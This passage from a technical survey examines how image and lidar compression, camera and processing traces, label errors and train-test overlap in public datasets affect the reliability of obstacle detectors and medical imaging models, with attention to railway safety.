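The detectors may have found some of those pedestrians but misplaced them. A detection needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count. A shift of 20 cm reduces the IoU of a box 60 cm wide to 0.5, while the same shift along a car 4.5 m long reduces it only to about 0.91. The detectors had trained only on uncompressed scans, so retraining on compressed ones would probably recover part of the loss.

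G-PCC preserved more detail than Draco in smaller files, but it took longer to compress and decompress a scan than the total time limit of 100 milliseconds for remote driving. Draco took 11 to 16 milliseconds. A remote driving system may therefore have to use Draco and lose more detail, while an archive can use G-PCC.

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector on compressed camera images and compressed lidar data from nuScenes. Image compression worsened detection most for pedestrians and motorcycles, while lidar compression worsened it most for traffic cones and pedestrians. The test set had only 81 samples, so these rankings are tentative.

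The paper also identifies an "optimal" setting by dividing mAP by file size. On that measure, an mAP of 20 with a 1 MB file ranks above an mAP of 50 with a 3 MB file. The top-ranked setting used the strongest image compression in the experiment and merged lidar points within cubes 75 cm wide. A safety engineer should instead set the lowest acceptable performance, then look for the smallest file size that achieves it.

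*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that H.265 harmed object detection in driving video far more than the older H.264, so a newer codec is not necessarily safer for a detector. Combining video with lidar reduced the loss from lidar compression by 2.8% to 18.6%.

Engineers can also adapt the compression to the model. *OASIS* (2026) describes a system that adjusts video compression while a vehicle is driving. The system reduced the data about sixfold and lowered task accuracy by less than 1.5%. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) tunes JPEG for neural networks and preserves more edge detail at the same bit rate. Both approaches tailor compression to particular tasks, so a developer who reuses the archived data for a different task would need to test it again.

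### Medical images

In *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026) trained four models to outline tumours on 86 lung tissue slides, then tested them on compressed images. The Dice score measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Size reduction | SegFormer | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
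|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| 5 times | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| 10 times | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.745 |
| 20 times | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.724 | 0.717 |
| 80 times | 0.546 | 0.749 | 0.546 | 0.591 |

Compressing the images fivefold barely lowered the Dice score, and compressing them tenfold lowered it by 1.4% to 2.6%. The paper concludes that convolutional networks tolerate compression better than transformers, a newer design. SegFormer, the only transformer tested, declined earliest, but ResNet-50, a convolutional network, ended at the same score. The models' predictions at tumour boundaries also became less certain before the Dice score fell much, which could serve as an early warning.

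How much compression a model tolerates depends on which image features it uses. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* compares neural networks with an older hand-designed program that diagnosed cancer from the size and position of glands. The older program tolerated files 99.6% smaller, while the networks tolerated reductions of less than 97%. The paper suggests that large structures survive heavy compression even when fine texture does not. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* reports 90% accuracy in detecting fractures on wrist X-rays with files 70% smaller, and just over 81% with files 90% smaller.

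Compressing an image a second time can change a model's results even when the difference is invisible. For *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025) took images of tissue slides already stored as JPEGs and converted them to DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Existing models performed about the same on the original and converted slides in 59 of 64 comparisons. In the worst of the other five, accuracy fell by about 4%, and some of the others were improvements. Training on converted slides significantly changed performance in only two of 24 comparisons, both times improving it slightly. Networks could often distinguish the two versions, so if compression differed between images of healthy and diseased tissue, a model could learn to rely on it instead of the tissue itself.

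Compressing an image a second time at a higher quality setting can change it more than reusing the original setting. A coefficient stored as 10 with a step of 10 stays at 10 if the second encoder uses the same step and the blocks line up. With a finer step of 7, the encoder divides 10 by 7 and rounds the result, 1.43, to 1, which decodes as 7. Mayer and colleagues found more significant differences after recompression at quality 90 than at the original 80. They suggest keeping the original settings, but they used different software for the two conversions, so the quality setting may not explain the result.

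### Setting a limit on the error

An error-bounded compressor keeps every stored value within a chosen distance of the original. Scientists use such compressors for simulation data. *Quantifying the Impact of Lossy Compression on Neural Generative Surrogate Modeling* (2026) proposes that compressing the training data for a network that imitates simulations should do no harm if the compression error is no larger than the error the network would make after training on uncompressed data.

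Allowing a compression error as large as the existing error may be too generous, because two independent errors of the same size combine into one that is 41% larger, unless training averages out the compression error. Still, other evidence suggests that moderate compression is often tolerable. *Transmission Factors for Lossy Compression of PDE Training Data* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 data reduction methods in seven machine learning applications that reached a similar conclusion.

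The rule does not carry over directly to obstacle detection. A network that imitates a simulation produces the same kind of values that the compressor changed, so the two errors have the same units. A detector takes in pixels but reports objects, so the compression error is measured in grey levels and the detection error in missed people. With an error limit of five grey levels, compression would preserve a person 20 levels brighter than the background but could erase one four levels brighter.

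*Transmission Factors* also describes a method for setting the tolerance from the spread between identical training runs. To adapt it, a developer could train several detectors on clean images and several on compressed ones, then check whether compression changes the miss rate by more than chance does. The test set would need enough small and distant obstacles to reveal a difference.

### How much compression is harmless

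The table lists the mildest useful settings from these experiments and what they cost.

| Task and source | Compression | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting everyday objects, Poyser and colleagues | JPEG quality 75 in use | 1.7 points of mAP, or 0.9 after retraining |
| Labelling street scenes, Katakol and colleagues | Training images 70 times smaller than PNG, clean images in use | 1.9 to 2.6 points overall, 2.6 to 2.8 for small objects |
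| Detecting pedestrians by lidar, Bragato and colleagues | Scans 28 to 32 times smaller in use | 0.9 to 3.3 points of average precision |
| Outlining lung tumours, Ji and colleagues | Images 5 times smaller in use | At most 0.003 of the Dice score |

For ordinary photographs, JPEG at quality 75 or above is a reasonable starting point for tests, but it is not a safety limit. None of these four experiments used railway images, and their scores are not miss rates. Gandor and Nalepa also found that all 5,000 validation photographs in COCO were already JPEGs, mostly at quality 96 or 90, so tests on such images measure only the effect of further compression.

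Suppose a test set shows 950 people nearby and 50 far away. Before compression, a detector misses 1% of the nearby people and 10% of the distant ones, about 15 in all. After compression, it still misses 1% of the nearby people but misses 50% of the distant ones, about 35 in all. A train that needs a kilometre to stop has to detect people while they are far away, yet the overall share of people found falls only from 98.6% to 96.6%.

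Gandor and Nalepa's experiment is closer to what an assessor needs. They counted missed objects at a fixed confidence threshold, tested every JPEG quality from 1 to 100, and scored objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels separately. In the images they inspected by eye, missed objects were the most common error. Even their smallest category is too coarse for a railway, because it groups a person 30 pixels tall with one five pixels tall. A rail developer should report the miss rate in narrower bands of height and contrast, using the codec and settings planned for service.

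## Tests of whether models learn the camera along with the object

The compression tests described so far compressed every class in the same way. In a real dataset, most images of one class may come from one camera or codec, and most images of another class from a different one. A model can then score better by recognising the camera or codec as well as the object. The cues are acquisition and processing traces, which are faint pixel patterns left by the camera, its settings, compression or resizing that people rarely notice.

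*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports links of this kind in LAION, a collection of web images with captions. Photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Typical apertures differ between photographs of weddings and eyewear, and typical exposure times differ between photographs of birds and kitchens. A model that can estimate focal length from the pixels can therefore use it to help recognise football, but this cue fails when a match is photographed with a phone. The hypothesis is that training on such data rewards a model for using camera traces, and that its predictions get worse when the link between those traces and the subject changes.

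### What frozen encoders retain

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers often download an encoder, freeze its weights and train a small classifier on its embeddings. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 frozen encoders of three kinds:

- Supervised encoders learned to classify ImageNet photographs.
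- Vision-language encoders, such as CLIP, learned to match images with their captions.
- Self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, learned without labels, mostly by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image.

The team processed each ImageNet photograph with a randomly chosen setting, then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding. Because the setting was random, the classifier could not infer it from the content of the photograph.

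Cameras cannot be randomly assigned to existing photographs, so to test for camera traces the team collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with metadata, ensured that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets, and masked the central 95% of each image. The mask stopped the encoders from recognising ImageNet objects, but the remaining border may still show, for example, whether a photograph was taken indoors.

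| Trace | Options | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality and colour resolution | 6 | 17% | Above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33% | Above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
| Resizing | 3 | 33% | Above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
| Interpolation method in resizing | 4 | 25% | Hardest of the processing traces, but well above chance for the best encoders |
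| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11% | Above 20% for every vision-language encoder, above 30% for some |

The JPEG qualities were 75, 85 and 95, all mild enough that most people would see no difference. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing, though they gave the best predictions for some camera attributes. Removing the mask improved predictions of camera attributes, which suggests that the content of a photograph is a clue to the camera settings.

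### When a matching trace outweighs the object

An encoder could retain these traces without making its predictions worse. To test whether the traces affect predictions, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the most common label among the reference images with the most similar embeddings. They varied which reference images had been processed in the same way as the test image.

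| Reference images of the correct class | Reference images of other classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same processing as the test image | Same processing | Baseline |
| Different | Different | Usually slightly below the baseline |
| Same | Different | Higher for sensitive encoders |
| Different | Same | Lower for sensitive encoders |

The second row resembles an ordinary robustness test, in which a developer trains on one kind of image and tests on another. It shows almost no problem, probably because the change makes the test image less similar to every reference image by about the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Compression traces change the ranking only when they differ between classes, so passing a standard compression test doesn't show whether a model relies on them.

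JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive. The last two rows show deliberately extreme cases, in which the team built a separate reference set for each test image. When the team gave the reference images random settings, accuracy was again only slightly below the baseline.

To test the effect of the camera, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, almost always with a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among many others. Every encoder did worse when the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. At least one encoder that was nearly perfect in the easier test fell below 85%. The experiment does not show which part of the camera causes this effect.

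### Measuring the link between metadata and labels

Ramos and colleagues could not say why encoders retain traces, since retraining large models is expensive and many training sets are private. Stojnić and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, looked for the cause in the training data. They measured links with Cramér's V, which describes how strongly two sets of categories go together:

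V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of images and k is the number of categories in whichever set has fewer. The chi-squared statistic, χ², compares the number of images in each combination of categories with the number expected if the two sets were unrelated. V ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link).

Suppose a dataset has 100 images of cats and 100 of dogs. If 60 of the cats and 40 of the dogs have JPEG quality 75, and the rest have quality 95, χ² is 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. In a balanced case like this one, V equals the difference between the shares of cat and dog images with quality 75, which is 60% minus 40%.

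V between JPEG settings and classes was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. In the example of cats and dogs, a V of 0.067 would correspond to a split of roughly 53% to 47%. Some of this association is due to chance, because a finite number of images never divides exactly evenly. Unrelated labels would give a V of about 0.03 in the smaller set, with about 1.28 million images, and 0.04 in the larger set, with 14 million. Correcting for this would leave about 0.04 and 0.05, so both links are weak, though the larger set's is still stronger.

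Four types of network retained more metadata after training on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet-1k, and their predictions were more sensitive to it. This fits the hypothesis but cannot confirm it, since ImageNet-21k also has more images and classes, and the training recipes differed slightly.

### Tying compression to the class

A controlled experiment removed those differences. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG variants by combining 11 qualities, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour. They then created several versions of ImageNet-1k:

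1. They assigned one variant at random to each of the 1,000 classes.
2. They recompressed every image. With probability p, an image received its class's variant, and otherwise a random one.
3. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each version.

V was roughly equal to p, so the team could raise the link from near zero to its maximum without changing the pictures' subjects.

As p rose, the JPEG variant became easier to predict from the embeddings. Resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture also became easier to predict, although the team had not tied them to the classes. The model had apparently become more responsive to fine pixel patterns in general. With no link between JPEG variant and class, JPEG prediction was close to chance and less accurate than with a model trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that even ImageNet's weak natural link has an effect.

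The effect on object recognition depended on the test images. On the original images, a weak link between variant and class did no noticeable harm, but accuracy fell as the link became strong. On test images recompressed with the same link as the training set, accuracy rose. At p = 100%, each variant is linked to about 45 classes, so a model that recognises the variant can rule out more than 950 of the 1,000 classes from that alone. On the original images, relying on the variant leads the model towards the wrong classes.

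Stojnić and colleagues found the same pattern in two vision transformers, and when they linked the classes to 13 degrees of resizing instead of JPEG variants. They also examined ResNet-50 block by block. In the model trained on the original images, JPEG settings became harder to predict in the deeper blocks, which is consistent with the network discarding that information. In the model trained with a strong link between JPEG settings and classes, the settings became steadily easier to predict with depth.

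### Camera settings and captions

Researchers can easily change an image's compression, but they can't change the camera settings after the photograph is taken. To study these settings, Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million LAION images with camera metadata. Software grouped the captions into 6,238 topics, which served as classes. The team then selected three subsets of 6.4 million images each and measured how strongly topic was linked to the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and ISO.

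| Subset | How the team selected it | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | For each combination of settings, only its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |
| Natural link | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker link | For each combination of settings, equal numbers from every topic | 0.166 |

A ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions was most easily misled by camera type when trained on the subset with the stronger link, and usually least misled when trained on the one with the weaker link. It also recognised objects worst with the stronger link and best with the weaker one. The results for predicting the metadata itself were less clear.

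This is weaker evidence than the JPEG experiment, because selecting images by topic and camera also changes which pictures the model sees. It shows, however, that the link can be substantial without anyone creating it. The natural value of 0.255 is not directly comparable with the ImageNet values, which describe JPEG settings.

### Why a held-out test set misses the problem

If a trace correlates with the label in a dataset, it will also do so in a held-out test set drawn at random from the same images, so a model can score well on the test by using the trace.

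The following numbers are invented. A railway receives images of staged obstacles from a supplier, mostly at JPEG quality 75. Its own recordings mostly show clear track and have quality 95. The held-out set has 1,000 obstacle images, 950 at quality 75 and 50 at quality 95. In service, every image has quality 95.

| Invented detector | Obstacles found at quality 75 | Obstacles found at quality 95 | Found in held-out set | Found in service |
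|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the JPEG trace | 931 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 96.1% | 60% |
| Ignores the JPEG trace | 855 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 90% |

The detector that misses four times as many obstacles in service scores better on the held-out test. A larger test set from the same source would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. If 95% of the clear-track images have quality 95, V in this example is 0.9. This is far higher than in ImageNet, but a dataset assembled from two suppliers could easily have a V that high.

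If the provenance record lists the quality of each file, the developer can score the two groups separately and see that the first detector missed 20 of the 50 obstacles at quality 95. If every obstacle image has quality 75, there are no obstacle images at quality 95 to score. The developer then needs either less compressed originals to save at both qualities or new recordings.

Research on estimating how far a photograph has been rotated produced a similar result by accident. Rotating a decoded JPEG photograph also rotates the faint grid between its blocks. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) reports that classification models trained on COCO used this grid to determine the angle. Outsiders at ORTUS AI had noticed this sensitivity in a published model and suspected the cause. On re-encoded images, two other kinds of model did better than every classification model built on the same network.

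### Removing the traces

One remedy is to alter the training images at random so that traces become less reliable. Stojnić and colleagues tried blurring, colour jitter (random changes in colour and brightness) and conversion to greyscale. Blurring alone made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to processing traces but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Using all three greatly reduced sensitivity to both. Ramos and colleagues had found a similar benefit from training a vision-language encoder with these alterations, although some encoders trained without them also retain little information about JPEG settings.

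The other remedy, adversarial removal, works on a finished encoder. It adds one linear layer to the frozen network and trains it in alternating steps:

1. A classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output.
2. The layer changes to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. It also moves apart images that share a setting, while keeping each embedding close to the original.

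The team repeated the two steps ten times. The table shows how each remedy affected a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. The last three columns give the gap, in percentage points, between tests where the trace favours the correct answer and tests where it favours a wrong one.

| Remedy | Accuracy | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
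| Altered training images | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial removal | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The remedies lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points here, although the abstract states that they do not sacrifice performance. With larger, widely used encoders, adversarial removal left accuracy unchanged or slightly better. Altering the training images also improved ResNet-50's results on unusual images, for example from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. An obstacle detector might lose more accuracy, because blur could hide a person only a few pixels wide, while ImageNet objects usually fill much of the picture.

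Adversarial removal used only JPEG labels, but it also reduced the gaps for resizing and camera type, so a developer may not need a separate remedy for every trace. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work on visible shortcuts such as watermarks, in which suppressing one shortcut strengthened others.

Replacing photographs with generated images did not remove the traces. A ResNet-50 trained on Stable Diffusion images, all stored at the same high JPEG quality, had a JPEG gap of 2.0 points and a resizing gap of 6.1 points. The generator had probably learned to reproduce traces from its own training photographs. The models trained with strong JPEG links were better at detecting generated images, which is one benefit of sensitivity to traces.

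### Networks that name the dataset

Older experiments tested whether a model can tell which dataset an image came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets. It identified the correct dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Given only cropped images of cars from five datasets, it was correct 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

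A model that can tell which dataset an image came from may be relying on something other than the camera. For example, one dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) defines capture bias as covering both the device and the photographer's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. Testing whether a model can name the dataset does not separate the device's effect from the photographer's.

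The task has since become easier for machines. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of three large web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp). The network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

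Liu and He degraded both the training and test images to check whether low-level traces explained the network's accuracy. Accuracy remained at 75% to 77% with added noise and 78% to 81% with blur, so they concluded that the network used more than such traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. The three collections have different typical image sizes, and shrinking the images to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 artificial textures with no recognisable content. When the textures started at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When they started at 640 by 640, a common size in CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% to CC.

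The texture test is good evidence that the networks use resizing traces, but two of the paper's other tests are less convincing. Shrinking images to 112 pixels and enlarging them again lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, but this also discards detail. The paper also grouped images by their DINOv2 embeddings, without using dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time, which the paper interprets as a sign that content differs little between datasets. However, the grouping might follow some other difference, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, even if content could identify the dataset.

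*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) provides evidence that content alone can identify the dataset an image came from. A language model given only a one-sentence machine-written caption of each image, which carries no pixel-level traces, still named the correct dataset 63.8% of the time. Accuracy was 73.2% with object outlines alone and 82.0% with the full images. Both content and traces evidently distinguish the datasets, but the experiments do not reliably show how much each contributes.

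A network trained to name datasets can use any difference between them, so if researchers suppress one cue, it will learn to use another. Such a difference helps a network recognise cars only if it is linked to cars. High accuracy at naming two datasets is therefore a warning to a developer who plans to combine them, especially if one supplies most of the obstacles and the other most of the clear track. It does not show that a detector trained on both will use the difference.

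### From general-purpose encoders to obstacle detectors

Most of this work used general-purpose encoders that classify or compare whole images, and none of it tested a certified detector. The results are still relevant to detector developers because they often start from weights trained on web photographs. Further training on the product's own images may weaken a model's dependence on traces, or strengthen it if traces correlate with objects in those images.

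Detectors also have to locate objects. A JPEG setting normally affects the whole image, so it can indicate that an obstacle is probably present but not where it is. This should make the shortcut less useful to a detector than to a classifier. It could still raise the detector's confidence in every box in images with one setting and lower it in the rest. At a fixed threshold, the detector would then fail to report faint obstacles in the lower-confidence images.

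A rail developer could measure this by repeating the JPEG experiment with its own detector. It would train several copies, each with a stronger link between compression and the presence of an obstacle, then count missed obstacles in test images without the link. This would show roughly how large V can get before misses increase, and the developer could compare that value with V in its real training data. The same test for cameras would require recordings of both obstacles and clear track from every camera in the training set.

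## Audits of public image datasets

A developer can measure the link between compression and labels only if someone recorded, or can recover, how each image was made. Auditors try to establish such facts about an existing dataset by reading its metadata, checking its labels or comparing its files. An audit can show that hundreds of pedestrians have no label, but not that the missing labels made a detector miss a particular person, because the detector may also have been trained on too few night images, or the person may have covered too few pixels. To find the cause, someone has to correct the fault, retrain the detector with everything else unchanged, and count the misses again.

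### Camera settings in COCO and VOC 2007

Tsotsos and colleagues looked up the camera settings for COCO and VOC 2007 images on Flickr to check whether an uneven mix of settings could explain the erratic scores Wu and Tsotsos found in the laboratory. Many of the images have no metadata, and their settings may differ from those of the rest.

Nearly 90% of the COCO images with metadata had a short exposure and an ISO of at most 800. Exposure times clustered around 1/60 of a second, and VOC 2007 had a similar distribution.

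The exposures called "short" here vary widely, because the team divided exposures of up to one second into eight equal steps to match the earlier laboratory tests. The shortest step includes everything up to an eighth of a second, in which time a train at 100 km/h travels 3.5 m. An audit for a railway would need much finer steps for short exposures, for example one for each doubling of the exposure time.

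The team also tested four detectors trained on COCO, using the validation images that had metadata. The detectors' scores were close to their published results for common settings but varied widely for rare ones, in much the same way for all four. Tsotsos and colleagues say this may reflect bias from the training data, but they warn that the number and type of objects, or the small number of images in the rare groups, could also explain it.

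The small sample is a serious caveat. About 2,900 of the 5,000 validation images have metadata, and only roughly 300 of those cover the 60 or so less common combinations of exposure and ISO. That is about five images per combination, in a dataset with 80 types of object. All four detectors processed the same images, so a few cluttered photographs could have lowered all four scores.

Tsotsos and colleagues argue that neural networks outperformed older, hand-designed vision programs partly because the images in the standard datasets were taken at camera settings that did not suit the older programs. They infer this from the small overlap between those settings and the ones at which the older programs had worked well in the laboratory. They did not run the older programs on COCO or VOC, so this remains a hypothesis.

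### Missing and misplaced labels

Roboflow (2020), a company that makes computer vision tools, hand-checked 15,000 images from a driving dataset released by the online school Udacity. It found problems in 4,986 of them, or 33%. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label, and 217 images had no labels at all despite showing vehicles, pedestrians or street lights. Some labels marked objects that were not there. According to VentureBeat, the images came from daytime drives in and around Mountain View, California, so even with perfect labels the dataset would not have covered night driving or other places.

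Roboflow counted the faults but did not measure their effect on a detector. It also released a corrected version, so two sets of labels now exist for the same images. A provenance record should therefore identify the label version as well as the dataset.

Later audits used several annotators for each object. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) re-annotated the pedestrians in KITTI and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or badly placed. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all the main classes in KITTI and to three other datasets. Annotators marked every possible object and drew a box around it, and at least 11 people judged what it was.

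The table shows missing labels as a share of the original labels. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed.

| Dataset | Original labels | Missing, all sizes | Missing, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,229 (3.6%) |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 3,654 (11.6%) | 761 (2.4%) |
| COCO | 36,781 | 16,219 (44.1%) | 2,685 (7.3%) |
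| KITTI | 39,597 | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |

Many of the gaps in KITTI are deliberate. Its makers marked some regions as "don't care" because they contained unlabelled objects, and the larger count includes those objects. A developer who uses the dataset but ignores these markings would train the network to treat the people in those regions as background.

The strict count is also unsuitable for railways. With the wide lens used for RailGoerl24, a person 1.7 m tall appears less than 40 pixels tall beyond about 44 m, so the count would exclude most of the people a train has to detect in time.

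Penquitt and colleagues also scored six detectors against the old and new labels. On the same KITTI images, the mAP of an unchanged YOLOv8-L fell from 74.7 to 26.7. It had probably learned from the old labels not to report objects in the "don't care" regions. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The paper describes the ranking of detectors as largely stable, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first.

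This experiment shows that missing labels can distort a test score, but it does not measure how much they harm training, because the team did not retrain the six detectors on the new labels for this comparison.

In an expert check of Cityscapes, the new labels still lacked 3.8% of the visible objects, compared with 11.1% for the original labels. Suppose a test set shows 10,000 people and its labels omit 380 of them. A detector that finds every labelled person and half of the 380 unlabelled people has a measured miss rate of zero but a true miss rate of 1.9%. An assessor who needs a rate below 0.1% therefore has to know how complete the test labels are.

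Software can help find label errors. The usual method runs a detector and flags confident detections that have no matching label, so it misses any person whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues found that existing methods missed up to 66% of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels.

Bounding boxes of the wrong size can matter too. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) quotes a practitioner who warns that underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance.

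### Training and test drives on the same streets

A dataset with correct labels can still give an unfair test if its test samples were recorded close to its training samples. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined recording locations in two common datasets for online mapping, in which a model predicts lane lines, road edges and crossings from a vehicle's sensors without a stored map. In nuScenes, 85.5% of the test samples were within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which was recorded in six American cities, the share was 41.9%.

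The datasets' makers had separated the drives by time, which is reasonable for detecting cars because they move between drives. Road edges do not move, so a model can recognise a street from its buildings and reproduce the map it learned there.

To test this, the researchers divided both datasets by place and retrained the models. Scores fell by more than 35 points of mAP on average on nuScenes and by more than 12 on Argoverse 2. The new test areas might simply have been harder, but two other findings suggest that the models had memorised streets:

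- Training one model on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 when the areas were separate.
- On the original split, another model drew a side road that no camera could see in the test images. After training on separate areas, it no longer did.

Whether this overlap is a fault depends on the operational design domain (ODD). If a train will only run on one line, its test should include recordings from that line. But those recordings are weak evidence of performance on any other line, and the test still needs obstacles that did not appear in training. The overlap in OSDaR23's suggested split should be judged the same way.

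### Medical collections built from other collections

Medical datasets can overlap because their makers copy from one another. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, compared 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the extra copies would leave 524,250 scans, a reduction of 7.2%.

That average understates the problem for anyone who trains on one dataset and tests on another. For this analysis, the team counted the 782 datasets from one repository as a single dataset, which left 253 datasets, and 136 of those shared scans with at least one other. The same liver scans appear under the names LiTS and MSD03. FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both contain scans from a third dataset, AutoPET, so training on one and testing on the other may put the same patients in both the training and test data.

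The team searched for copies with perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when an image changes only slightly:

1. Software shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 by 16 by 16 points.
2. It records a 1 for each point brighter than the scan's median and a 0 for the rest, which gives 4,096 bits.
3. It flags two scans as duplicates if their codes differ in at most 100 bits.

In a manual check, 989 of 1,000 flagged pairs were real duplicates. Of 4,000 pairs that the method had not flagged, 974 were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions of the same scan. Each of those 4,000 pairs consisted of a scan and its closest match, so duplicates would be far rarer among random pairs. The method can also miss copies that have been cropped or rotated. Adjusted searches and manual tracing of datasets accounted for more than half of the total duplicates.

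A code this coarse could give false matches between railway images, because two independent recordings of empty track may look almost the same. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) notes the same problem with brain scans and therefore compared the pixels of each suspected pair.

Asare examined a widely used collection of brain scans that combines three earlier datasets. In the copy Asare tested, 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Six models classified 94.5% to 95.6% of all the test images correctly. On the 773 images that had no duplicate or known patient in common with the training set, their accuracy was only 90.3% to 91.7%, so their error rates were almost twice as high. Removing images may also have changed the mix of tumour types, so the duplicates may not explain the whole difference.

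The original test also hid differences between the models. After Asare removed copies of the training images from another dataset, the models' accuracy on 1,675 images from that dataset ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. MedSigLIP-448, the only model pretrained specifically on medical images, had the lowest accuracy.

In the brain collection, almost all images without a tumour come from one of the three sources, so a model could learn to recognise the source instead of the tumour. Collections of chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic had similar faults. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* cites a review that assessed more than a hundred public COVID-19 datasets for risk of bias, and most failed. Sicker patients were often X-rayed lying down, which changes the direction of the beam, and a model could use that difference to predict how ill they were.

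Data obtained directly from a hospital may also not be independent of public datasets. *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis as a Use Case* describes a project in which some of the X-rays obtained from hospitals were already in COVIDx, a public collection. One of the hospitals had earlier shared its images with another public dataset.

Copies often lose the records that would reveal such links. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) studied medical datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where anyone can upload data, and found vague licences, duplicates and missing metadata. *VIDS* (2026) gives four well-known medical datasets an average of 8% for provenance. It scored them against its own proposed standard, but three of the four had no record of how individual annotations were made.

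Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a short machine-readable form, called MAP, to accompany each collection. It lists the source datasets, whether the collection uses all or part of each, the processing steps and any duplicates removed. The form would make overlaps much easier to trace if the collection's makers fill it in correctly.

### How many projects share the same data

A fault in one popular dataset can affect many projects. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured dataset reuse in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For the median research task, the coefficient reached 0.60 in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015.

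In half of the computer vision tasks, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved data created for a different task. The corresponding figure for language tasks was 27.4%. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

The catalogue depends on volunteers and automatic searches, so its task labels contain errors. Koch and colleagues also could not distinguish researchers who added new labels to an old dataset from those who used it unchanged. Using an old dataset unchanged is riskier, because its labels may leave out what the new task needs.

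Later counts cover other fields and use other methods, so they cannot show whether concentration has risen since.

| Source | Field | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *DataFinder* (2023) | Several fields of machine learning | More than half of papers with a public dataset used one of their field's five most popular |
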